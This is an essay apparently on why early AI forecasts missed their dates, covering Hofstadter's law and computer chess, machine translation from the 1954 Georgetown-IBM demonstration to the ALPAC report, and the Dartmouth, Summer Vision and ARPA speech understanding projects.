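Douglas Hofstadter tells the best-known version of the story in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he uses chess as an example of recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. To find the best move, a program tries each legal move and evaluates the resulting position for the opponent. This requires finding the opponent's best move, which the program does by running the same procedure from the opponent's side. The calls have to stop somewhere, so at a chosen depth the program scores the position directly, for instance by counting pieces, and passes the scores back up.

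The number of positions a chess program must consider grows very quickly with the depth of its search. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking four half-moves ahead leads to about 1.5 million final positions, and looking eight ahead leads to about 2.3 trillion. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the program's choice. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the 2.3 trillion to about 3 million.

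Hofstadter then remarks that in the early days of computer chess, people used to estimate that a program would be world champion in ten years, and that after ten years had passed, the day still seemed more than ten years away. He doesn't name anyone who made this estimate, but offers it as one more piece of evidence for a "rather recursive" law: "It always takes longer than you expect, even when you take into account Hofstadter's ..."

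Hofstadter's law can't be literally true of every estimate for a job unless the job never ends. If a job takes forty years, an estimate of fifty is too long, and anyone who keeps raising an estimate by at least some fixed amount each time will eventually pass forty.

A more charitable reading is that people correct their estimates by too little each time. Suppose that someone first estimates $e$ years, adds $a$ years on remembering the law, and on remembering it again adds only a fraction $r$ of the previous addition, and so on. However often they repeat this, the estimate never exceeds

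$$e + a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = e + \frac{a}{1-r}$$

If a forecaster in 1957 had estimated ten years, added five as a first correction, and made each later correction half the one before, the total would never have passed twenty years. The forecast would have fallen at least twenty years short of 1997, however many times the forecaster took the law into account. Doubling the estimate each time would have reached forty years after two corrections. On this reading, the law describes the anchoring that makes margins for slippage too small. Anyone can write down a large number, but anchoring limits how large an estimate people can believe.

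The law fits its own example, computer chess, less well. Deep Blue won eighteen years after the book came out, so people who thought in 1979 that a computer champion was more than ten years away were right. If one of them had started with an estimate of ten years and doubled it to allow for the law, the forecast would have been 1999, two years too late. The law fits Simon's prediction and the 1968 bet, but by the late 1970s forecasters could overcorrect, as Levy did.

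A predicted date can keep receding even when forecasters are unbiased. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each year without a solution is evidence that it is hard, so a sensible forecaster may expect a longer remaining wait after ten years of failure than at the start.

### Hofstadter's own chess forecast

Later in the book, Hofstadter speculates that no program built only for chess will be able to beat everyone. Some programs may be able to, he writes, but they will be generally intelligent and just as temperamental as people. He imagines asking one for a game and hearing that it is bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

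In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes this passage and says that events have "thoroughly disproved" it. He was writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, when the machine could beat almost anyone but not everyone. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov the following year proved Davis right. He stresses how narrow the machine was. It could produce extraordinarily good moves, but it had no notion of a strategy or a fork and couldn't answer "What is checkmate?"

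Davis nevertheless thinks that Hofstadter was right "in a deeper sense". He thinks the book's real theme is the ability to step outside a system and think about it from a higher level. Kasparov did this in 1996, when he worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploited them. Davis adds that even if a later program overcame this ability within a chess match, a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who can't.

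After the 1997 result, chess no longer provided evidence for this defence. The remaining claim, about intelligence in general, may well be true, but Hofstadter had speculated that chess at the highest level *required* general intelligence. If no chess result could count against the defence, it can't justify a forecast about chess. Hofstadter later said that he wouldn't have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat the champion.

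### Heuristics and brute force

Simon and Newell expected computers to master chess using heuristics that resembled human judgment. Their own program considered only a few moves at a time, chosen for reasons a player might give, such as protecting the king or controlling the centre. Mac Hack also selected plausible moves. The Northwestern programs did the same until 1973, when their programmers switched to brute force, which meant examining every legal move to a fixed depth. Belle, Deep Thought and Deep Blue all relied mainly on fast, broad search, with refinements such as looking further ahead in critical lines.

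One reason the human-style approach disappointed is that people don't know how they play. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes McCarthy as saying that we are not very good at identifying the heuristics we ourselves use. He said that alpha-beta pruning, for example, characterizes human play, but that the earliest chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, did not notice it. Berliner concluded that a program could not play in the human style until it could learn, because nobody could adjust all the necessary knowledge by hand. He doubted that anyone would try again after the success of brute force. DeepMind tried in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and used a neural network to guide a much more selective search.

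Forty years hardly looks like a delay for the method that eventually worked, because it depended on much faster computers. Bernstein's program looked four half-moves ahead and considered seven moves at each step, which gives about 2,400 final positions. It took about eight minutes per move, so it examined roughly five positions a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, or 40 million times as many. An increase of that size takes a little over 25 doublings, or 38 years at one doubling every eighteen months. Ten years allow fewer than seven doublings, a factor of about a hundred. The comparison is crude, since Bernstein's program spent much of its time deciding which moves to consider, and Deep Blue had purpose-built chips. Nobody in 1957 could have known how long computers would keep improving at this rate, either. But the comparison suggests that a program would not have beaten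 the world champion by 1967, however well the early researchers had managed their projects.

Simon and Newell defined a problem as well structured if known and feasible computation could solve it. Chess in 1957 had explicit rules and a method of search that Shannon had described in 1950, but searching to the necessary depth was not feasible. Simon and Newell thought chess needed judgment. Faster machines turned it into the kind of problem that operations research had been solving all along. A member of the Deep Blue team told Scientific American that the field had needed fifty years because chess, despite being so well defined, was still enormously complex.

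The main error was about method, and the best evidence for this is that it made different people wrong in opposite directions. Simon thought chess needed human-like judgment and that computers were about to acquire it, so his date was much too early. Hofstadter also thought chess needed human-like intelligence, but he believed this was a long way off, so he ruled out the kind of program that won eighteen years later. Levy was pessimistic in 1976 for a similar reason. He was struck by how little conceptual progress the field had made in twenty years, but little turned out to be needed. The planning fallacy predicts optimism, so it can help explain why Simon thought his own approach was close to success, but not why Hofstadter and Levy made the opposite mistake.

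The planning fallacy fits the final stage better, when a team knew its method and was estimating its own work. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who had built Deep Thought, wrote that their next machine might defeat the world champion as early as 1992. Their method worked, but it took them seven years instead of two. Because they offered the date as a hope rather than a commitment, the ratio of 3.5 probably overstates their error. Still, the machine needed new chips, a great deal of testing and a second match, which are ordinary delays in an engineering project.

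## Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

Unlike chess, Russian and English have rules that nobody could write down in full, so people forecasting machine translation could easily have overlooked a whole class of difficulty. Kahneman blamed the failure of his own plan on such unknown unknowns, obstacles that forecasters can't allow for because they haven't thought of them. We can check whether they were also to blame in machine translation, because years before the best-known forecast, some of the people involved wrote down what they expected to be hard.

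### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer at the company's New York headquarters translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, director of Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, organised the demonstration with IBM. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, calls the result "an unqualified success".

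The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules, which used numbered tags on the dictionary entries. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* carried tag 110, which made the machine look back for tag 21. It found that tag on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule chose between meanings. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its tag made the machine check the tag on an earlier word. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), the machine chose "of". Newsweek (1954) described a third case, the root *ugl*, which can mean coal or angle. The machine used the word's ending to choose the meaning.

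Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, lists 65 sentences from the experiment. Most use one of four verbs (prepare, obtain, produce and determine), and many are nearly identical, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "They obtain copper out of ore". The linguists had settled on the rules first, then written Russian sentences and placed the tags so that each sentence would translate correctly. Success with those sentences was therefore weak evidence that the system could translate sentences written by other people.

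### Dostert's forecast

Dostert conceded that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". IBM printed the forecast in its press release, and Kenny (1954) repeated it in the *Christian Science Monitor*. The forecast implied a date between January 1957 and January 1959.

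Dostert planned for linguists to compile a separate dictionary for each technical field and add more rules, perhaps as many as a hundred for scientific and technical writing. IBM would design a machine specially for translation. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM and the Georgetown scholars each expected to finish their part in three to five years. Dostert also told reporters that machines for reading printed text might arrive in three to five years, according to Ubell (1954) in the *New York Herald Tribune*.

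This is an inside view, and every item on the list was either more of something the demonstration already had or faster equipment for it. The figures were also optimistic compared with the demonstration itself. Hutchins reports Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for every 42 words, and at that rate 20,000 words would need 480 rules. Fewer could be enough, since the original six would also apply to many of the new words. But the linguists had picked those six because they had the broadest effect, so each further rule would probably have a narrower one.

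The list also omitted the main costs. Some reporters thought punching text onto cards would be the bottleneck. When the US Air Force ran a translation service ten years later, preparing the input accounted for 11% of the cost and correcting the output for 31%.

Dostert's date was closer to a project estimate than Simon's chess forecast, because Dostert meant to do much of the work himself. He may have been trying to attract funds, and government officials were in the audience. But Hutchins describes him as a sceptic who changed his mind at the field's first conference, in 1952, so he may well have believed the forecast.

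### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had organised that conference. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had appointed him in 1951 largely to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he became the field's best-known critic. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, Bar Hillel (1959) told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) supported this with a short example in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and at last finds it: "The box was in the pen."

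"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose between them. English readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, and that a toy box fits only in a playpen. The passage doesn't give these sizes, and no dictionary or translation program of the time contained them.

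Looking at more of the surrounding text doesn't help either, because a machine could store the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still lack the fact it needs. Bar-Hillel gives a second pair of sentences to show that clues from neighbouring words can mislead. A program that associates "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly pick the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrongly pick it in "The inkstand was in the pen".

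Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts as they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

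The example proves less than its fame suggests. Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. He concluded that a machine could not match a qualified human translator unless a person corrected its output, which does not rule out machines being useful. His claim that no *imaginable* program could choose the right meaning of "pen" now looks too strong, because large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can readily answer questions about whether a toy box fits inside a pen.

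Another of Bar-Hillel's arguments bears more directly on forecasting. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the twenty words in a Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. It has cut tens of thousands of possible versions to $3^4 = 81$, so it seems to have done nearly all of the work. He thought the rest would take many times as much effort, and that some of it was impossible. Anyone who estimated the remaining time from the progress so far would set dates much too early.

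### Wiener's warning and Weaver's answer

The idea of machine translation owed much to Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation. In March 1947 Weaver (1947) wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, to ask whether a computer could translate. In that first letter he mentioned "multiple meanings" as a difficulty, but thought it would be much smaller in scientific texts.

Wiener replied that the boundaries of words were too vague, and their connotations too extensive, for any mechanical translation scheme to be very promising. He gave the example of Basic English, a simplified English with a small vocabulary, in which a few words like "get" have many meanings. Weaver thought this had "a rather easy answer", which was to have the machine treat every pair of words as a single word. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, that meant only $2{,}000^2$, or four million, entries.

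That solves the problem of storing phrases but not of choosing between their meanings. One can get over a wall or get over an illness, and listing both senses of "get over" in a dictionary doesn't determine which one applies. Weaver (1949) addressed this problem in *Translation*, a memorandum he sent to about two hundred people. He imagined reading a book through a hole one word wide, so that a reader couldn't tell whether "fast" meant rapid or motionless. If the hole also showed $N$ words on either side, the meaning would become clear at some value of $N$. Weaver saw that a dictionary could not list every such phrase, since 2,000 words can form eight billion three-word phrases, but he thought there would be some reasonable way to use the context.

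Bar-Hillel found the flaw in Weaver's reasoning, which was the tacit assumption that a computer could tell a word's meaning from the words around it, as an intelligent reader can. Such a reader also draws on background knowledge. Bar-Hillel added that nearly everyone in the field had made the same assumption as Weaver.

Ambiguity was a known difficulty that people discounted. Weaver raised it himself, Wiener gave it as a reason for not trying, and the Georgetown linguists wrote a rule to deal with it. Hutchins finds in *Looking back to 1952* that the main issues at the first conference, which Dostert attended, have occupied researchers ever since. But people had missed why ambiguity is hard. Bar-Hillel wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody in machine translation had pointed out the need for knowledge of the world. Wiener's letter supports him, because Wiener objected to the vague boundaries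 and connotations of words rather than to missing facts.

So some of the problem was an unknown unknown, but I put more weight on the part people knew about. A planner who took Wiener seriously could have allowed extra time for ambiguity without understanding its cause. Weaver was more careful than Dostert. He gave no date, apologised for his probable naivety and thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable.

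### The ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for machine translation research for about a decade. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human correction, and that "none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct it, and the corrected text took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

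ALPAC estimated what a government agency would pay to have 11 million Russian words translated in a year:

| Method | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine, with human correction | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine, uncorrected | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

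The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, used part-time translators who worked at home. It had 4,000 under contract and needed only about 300 in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators for machines to fill.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, asked 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian to rate the intelligibility of translated sentences on a nine-point scale. Three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output reduced these gaps to 11% and 13%.

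The committee also worked out when uncorrected output would save money. If $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, $W$ is a reader's hourly cost, $N$ is the number of readers, and $T_H$ and $T_M$ are the hours each reader needs per 1,000 words, the saving is

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

With ALPAC's figures, this saving is $21.60 - 7.63 - 0.80N$ dollars, so the machine is cheaper only for documents with 17 readers or fewer. One agency routinely made 175 copies, which would turn the saving into a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words. But ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, even though it warned elsewhere that agencies were paying for translations nobody read.

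Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, disputes several other points. ALPAC said the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, but he thinks $12–13 million is closer for research in the United States. He considers it a major flaw that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. He also objects that it looked only at the US government's need for translations from Russian. In his view, it stressed the complaints about correcting machine output too, though eight translators had found this harder than translating, eight easier and six about the same. But he agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

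ALPAC's appendices help to show where the forecast had gone wrong. In four machine-translated articles, multiple meanings and ambiguities accounted for 458 of 1,252 corrections, or 37%. In a larger count of 7,573 corrections, 35% were for missing words, more than half of them "a", "an" or "the" (Russian has no articles), and 13% were for word order. Unlike the ambiguity in Bar-Hillel's playpen example, the missing articles and wrong word order were mostly failures of grammar, which the Georgetown linguists had expected to handle with more rules.

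Some evidence suggests that people in the field learned slowly from missed dates. Bar-Hillel complained in 1960, after Dostert's five years had passed, that researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into thinking that the real thing was "just around the corner". Yet even he was optimistic about partly mechanised translation. In a section heading of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he promised that a commercial, high-quality form of it would come "in the Near Future". Six years later, ALPAC rated corrected machine output only fair and found it more expensive than hiring contractors.

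### When the forecast came true

How late Dostert was depends on what counts as working translation:

| Meaning | First met | Years after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Readable English from selected sentences | January 1954 | 0 |
| A regular service with human correction, for one pair of languages | February 1964 | 10 |
| Nearly automatic translation in one narrow field | 1977 | 23 |
| Rough translation of general text in several languages, free to anyone | 1997 | 43 |
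| The standard of a professional translator, for general text | Disputed | – |

The 1964 date is for the Air Force service, which translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day. Georgetown's own system was running by 1963 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at the Italian laboratory of Euratom, the European atomic energy agency. The 1977 system, Météo, translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French, and the 1997 system was AltaVista's Babel Fish website.

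Counting the Air Force service as fulfilling Dostert's forecast is too generous. He had forecast translation for several languages, and he expected people to revise the style of the output, not to repair its meaning. The weather bulletins met the second condition fairly well but not the first. A fair date therefore probably lies between 1977 and 1997, which makes the wait about five to nine times his upper figure of five years. If the Air Force service counts, the wait was only twice that figure, about the same ratio as for the students' weekly tasks. The forecast was worded so loosely that we can tell Dostert was too optimistic, but not by how much.

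The original sentences can't show whether machine translation has met the higher standards. Fifty-eight years after the demonstration, CIO reported that a smartphone could translate them in about ten seconds, but the 701 had needed only six or seven. Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of a qualified human translator. Microsoft researchers claimed in 2018 to have reached it for Chinese-to-English news, but others soon found that judges favoured the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. Large language models have since become strong translators between widely used languages, but they are weaker in languages with little written text, so no single date can be given for meeting Bar-Hillel's standard.

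## Three early AI projects with written deadlines

Dostert's forecast for machine translation mixed a plan for his own team with a prediction about the whole field. Three other early projects come closer to what Kahneman and Tversky described, because the people who wrote down the goals and dates were going to do much of the work themselves. They are the Dartmouth summer study of 1956, the Summer Vision Project of 1966 at MIT, and the speech understanding programme that the US defence research agency ARPA funded from 1971 to 1976. People often quote the first two plans as examples of absurd optimism, though both were less ambitious than their reputation suggests. The speech programme had numerical goals, and one team claimed to have met them all on time.

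### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked for money to hold "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" there the following summer. The colleagues were Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of the IBM computer that had translated Dostert's sentences.

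*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from a conjecture, with no date attached, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their forecast, a single sentence, was that well-chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if they worked together for a summer.

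An advance on one of the four problems would have met the forecast, which didn't define "significant" and applied only if the group actually worked together. The proposers also admitted that they had little to start from. They said nobody had precisely formulated their idea about language or worked out any examples of it. They thought networks of artificial neurons needed more theory. They suggested that creativity might come from adding some randomness to orderly thinking, but called this idea "clearly incomplete".

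"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" said that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. This was badly wrong for chess, since Deep Blue examined about 40 million times as many positions per second as the program of 1957. A planner who thinks the necessary machines already exist will expect progress to depend on cleverness, so a summer of work by clever people may seem like a lot.

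The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses. Two of its officers, Robert Morison and Warren Weaver, were sceptical at first, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Weaver had been hopeful about machine translation, his own idea, so his scepticism fits the pattern of people being more cautious about other people's plans than about their own.

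It is hard to credit the meeting itself with an advance on any of the four problems. Most participants came for only part of the summer, so the proposers' condition was not really met. The best candidate is the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, but Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had developed it separately with Air Force money, and Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth to report on it. The meeting did give the field a name and bring its future leaders together. McCarthy then worked at IBM for a time, and he and Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy discussed how far the meeting was the beginning of AI and said that settling the question would take a historian.

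Dartmouth is a poor example of the planning fallacy because its proposers never gave a date for solving AI. Their one forecast was too vague for anyone to show it was wrong.

### The Summer Vision Project

Eleven years later, Seymour Papert wrote *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), a plan for the summer workers in MIT's AI group. Its primary goal was to write programs that would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The programs would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

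In July, the plan was for the programs to analyse scenes containing balls, cylinders and bricks that didn't overlap and had faces of uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. In August they were to handle similar objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it or a cylindrical battery, against complicated backgrounds. They would then move on to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

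Papert's plan divided the work into ten parts and assigned them to eleven people. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings and had a share in four of the parts. The team also included Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the chess program Mac Hack, and Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award for work on distributed computing. In the popular version of the story, Minsky told Sussman to connect a camera to a computer over the summer and get the computer to describe what it saw. Minsky may well have said something like that.

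People also exaggerate the goal. In *The summer vision project*, Jayatilaka (2023) describes the project as a plan to solve most of the open problems in computer vision in one summer, and jokes that it is still unfinished 57 summers later. Papert aimed to build "a significant part of a visual system". He did not mention moving objects, faces or outdoor scenes. Present-day programs can easily name a cup or a battery in a photograph.

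Even so, the plan was far too optimistic. Papert chose the task partly because he thought it would split into sub-problems that people could work on independently. But he also wrote that programs couldn't separate objects from background without considerable analysis of their shapes and surfaces, so the first two goals were inseparable in practice. A program needs to know where an object ends before it can measure the object's shape, and it often needs some idea of the shape to find where the object ends. Papert had noticed this dependence, yet he gave the workers a few weeks to build the parts separately and make them work together.

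Most of *The Summer Vision Project* is a list of programs to write, with somebody's name beside each. The memo contains no estimate of how long each part would take and no allowance for a part that failed. This is much like the think-aloud experiment, in which students thought about their plans and hardly ever about what might go wrong.

A list of parts can also hide how hard one of them is. Papert could spell out what the program should look for in a cylinder. One face was smooth and convex, and the other had four edges, opposite edges being parallel. He didn't describe a cup this way, and it's hard to see how he could have, because cups differ in shape and material, and their outlines change with the angle of view. Mitchell's explanation seems right here. People recognise cups without effort, so moving from cylinders to cups looks like a small extension to make in August.

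The workers wrote some of the programs. A memo called *Summer Vision Programs* apparently describes the ones Lamport wrote. Decades later he did not remember the memo and thought it had no technical interest. There is no sign that the whole system was working by September. Minsky and Papert (1969), *1968–1969 Progress Report*, still discusses computer vision in detail, and Minsky and Papert (1970), *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, still has a section on "The Vision Project". By the end of 1970 the laboratory had a robot that could look at a simple arrangement of blocks and build a copy of it. In some ways that was harder than the July goal, though it didn't involve balls or cylinders. Programs that reliably named everyday objects in ordinary scenes came only in the 2010s, with neural networks trained on huge collections of labelled photographs.

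If we count from 1966 to 2012, the August goal took more than 200 times as long as planned, against about four times for Kahneman's textbook. Ordinary underestimation doesn't produce a ratio that large. It is so large partly because two months is a very short plan, but mainly because the workers needed methods, data and computers that didn't exist. But the memo was meant to organise summer workers, and Papert may not have believed that they would get as far as recognising cups. Nobody had to risk anything on the schedule, and a laboratory loses little by giving its students too much to do.

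### The specification for speech understanding

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand connected speech, in which people talk without pausing between words. A committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, had advised against a programme to build one. Roberts went ahead and asked a study group under Allen Newell what was possible.

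William Woods, a group member from the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, described the group's answer at a meeting four years later. According to Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the group had to say whether anyone could, within three years, build a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that worked in real time with noisy input and understood any number of speakers. After a couple of days, its members replied that they couldn't do that at all, but they thought they had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives, and that it was worth the risk.

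The group allowed two-thirds more time and cut the vocabulary by nine-tenths. It also asked for good conditions and let the teams restrict what speakers could say. Several of its members, including Woods and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, went on to build the systems, so the group was partly estimating its own work.

Reddy's team demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compares it with the goals of 1971:

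| Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech | Yes |
| Many cooperative speakers | Five (three men and two women) |
| Quiet room | Computer terminal room |
| Good microphone | Close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences each |
| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Artificial syntax | On average, 33 words could come next |
| A task that limits what people say | Retrieving documents |
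| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million instructions per second of speech | 28 million |
| Working within five years | Yes |

A semantic error occurs when the system gets the meaning of a sentence wrong. Counting semantic errors is more lenient than requiring every word to be right, since a system that mistakes "the" for "a" can usually still find the right document.

The speed goal is less impressive than it looks, because the group had assumed a computer that ran 100 million instructions per second and allowed a system to take about three times as long as the speaker. Harpy would have easily kept up with the speaker on that machine, but would have needed 28 seconds for each second of speech on one that ran a million instructions per second. Reddy put the cost at about $5 a sentence.

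### How Harpy worked and what it left out

The Harpy team compiled the vocabulary, the grammar and the pronunciations of each word into a single network in advance. Every path through the network was one pronunciation of one permitted sentence. As the sound came in, the program compared it with the possible paths and kept only the best one and those that matched nearly as well. With this method, called beam search, the program did not have to follow every path or go back after a wrong choice.

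Harpy could therefore recognise only sentences that the team had allowed for. The important figure is the average branching factor of 33, which is roughly how many words could come next at each point in a sentence. If every word in the vocabulary could follow every other, a six-word sentence would have about

$$1011^6 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}$$

possibilities. With 33 choices for each word, there are

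$$33^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{9}$$

so the grammar had ruled out all but about one in a billion before Harpy heard anything.

Vocabulary size is therefore a poor measure of how hard a speech task is. In 1975 Reddy showed the workshop a table of tasks that other systems had used, including an IBM task with 250 words but an effective branching factor of only about 7. By that measure it was easier than recognising strings of digits, where any of ten words can come next.

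Hearsay-II, a second Carnegie Mellon system, misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a looser, more complex one. The team measured both rates on sentences it had also used for training, so the rates would probably have been higher on new sentences. Bolt, Beranek and Newman built HWIM for managing a travel budget. Wolf describes its grammar as allowing "a relatively habitable subset of natural English", which people could presumably use without first learning what they were allowed to say. HWIM also had a vocabulary of more than 1,000 words, but it did not come as close to the goals as Harpy did.

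Harpy's accuracy also depended on settings for individual speakers. In a separate test with strings of digits, it got 2% of the words wrong. When the team replaced the individual settings with general ones and tried 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, the error rate rose to 7%. Over the telephone it rose to 11%.

### Whether the programme succeeded

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. He had helped to set the goals and had led the winning team, so he was not a neutral judge. But every line of his comparison supports his claim except perhaps the one about speakers, because five people may not count as "many".

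However, the National Research Council reports that the programme began without full details of how the tests would work, and that some researchers, including managers at ARPA, thought it had failed. Their objection has some force. The study group had permitted an artificial syntax without saying how restrictive it could be, so a team could reduce its errors by allowing fewer sentences. There's no evidence that the Harpy team chose its grammar cynically, and 33 choices per word is far from trivial. But the results for Hearsay-II suggest that nobody would have met the goal in 1976 if the group had specified ordinary English.

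So the team may have met its deadline partly by doing an easier version of the task. When a date is fixed and one part of the specification is open, a team that runs into unexpected difficulty can deliver a narrower result instead of a later one. A historian who records only whether projects finished on time would miss this.

The programme ended in 1976. Roberts had intended a further five years of work, but ARPA did not fund it. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had been in the study group and had earlier run ARPA's computing office, later said that the project met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". He thought it had not produced an obviously good device to show people.

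The lack of further funding is weak evidence of failure, because money was short before anyone had seen the results. At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, ARPA's Major Carlstrom said funding was "reaching a very strained point" and the agency would probably find it hard to pay as much as before. ARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech recognition in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to test the systems.

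The programme also produced useful methods. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present Hearsay-II as a general framework in which independent programs cooperate on a problem, and researchers used it far beyond speech. An earlier Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, used a statistical model to find the most likely sentence. Its author, James Baker, later co-founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a program for general dictation of connected speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

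That product gives a rough idea of how late the study group would have been if it had accepted Roberts's original request. He had wanted 10,000 words within three years, and a product on that scale arrived after 26 years, nearly nine times as long. Even then it did not fully meet his request, because it had to be trained to each user's voice and worked best in a quiet room. The researchers were on time for the goal they accepted, but would have been more than twenty years late for the one Roberts first proposed.

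### Why the five-year plan could succeed

| | Dartmouth | Summer Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 2 months | About 2 months | 5 years |
| Goal | An advance on at least one of four problems | Kinds of object to recognise, with no error rate | Limits on errors, vocabulary and computing |
| Working predecessor | A few programs for games and logic | A program for blocks, using a different method | Small systems for connected speech |
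| Result by the deadline | Too vague to judge | Missed | Met by one system |

A precise goal doesn't make a plan realistic. Papert's goals for July were quite specific, but his workers still missed them. The speech group's numbers were useful mainly because its members had to ask whether each one was achievable and could refuse the ones that weren't. Papert had nobody to negotiate with, and his plan for August removed the restrictions that made the July task manageable. The speech researchers kept their quiet room, good microphone and artificial syntax for all five years.

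The difference in predecessors is smaller than it first appears. By 1963 Roberts had written a program at MIT that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of simple blocks from photographs. Papert could have built on it, but his plan started from surfaces instead of lines, which he described as an original feature. For speech, the 1969 Stanford thesis *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* reported recognising connected speech at close to the speed of talking, with accurate results in every trial, though the tasks were small. Reddy wrote of an "almost total lack of experience" with connected speech when the programme started. That seems too strong given the thesis, but the 1,000-word goal was certainly well beyond anything that worked.

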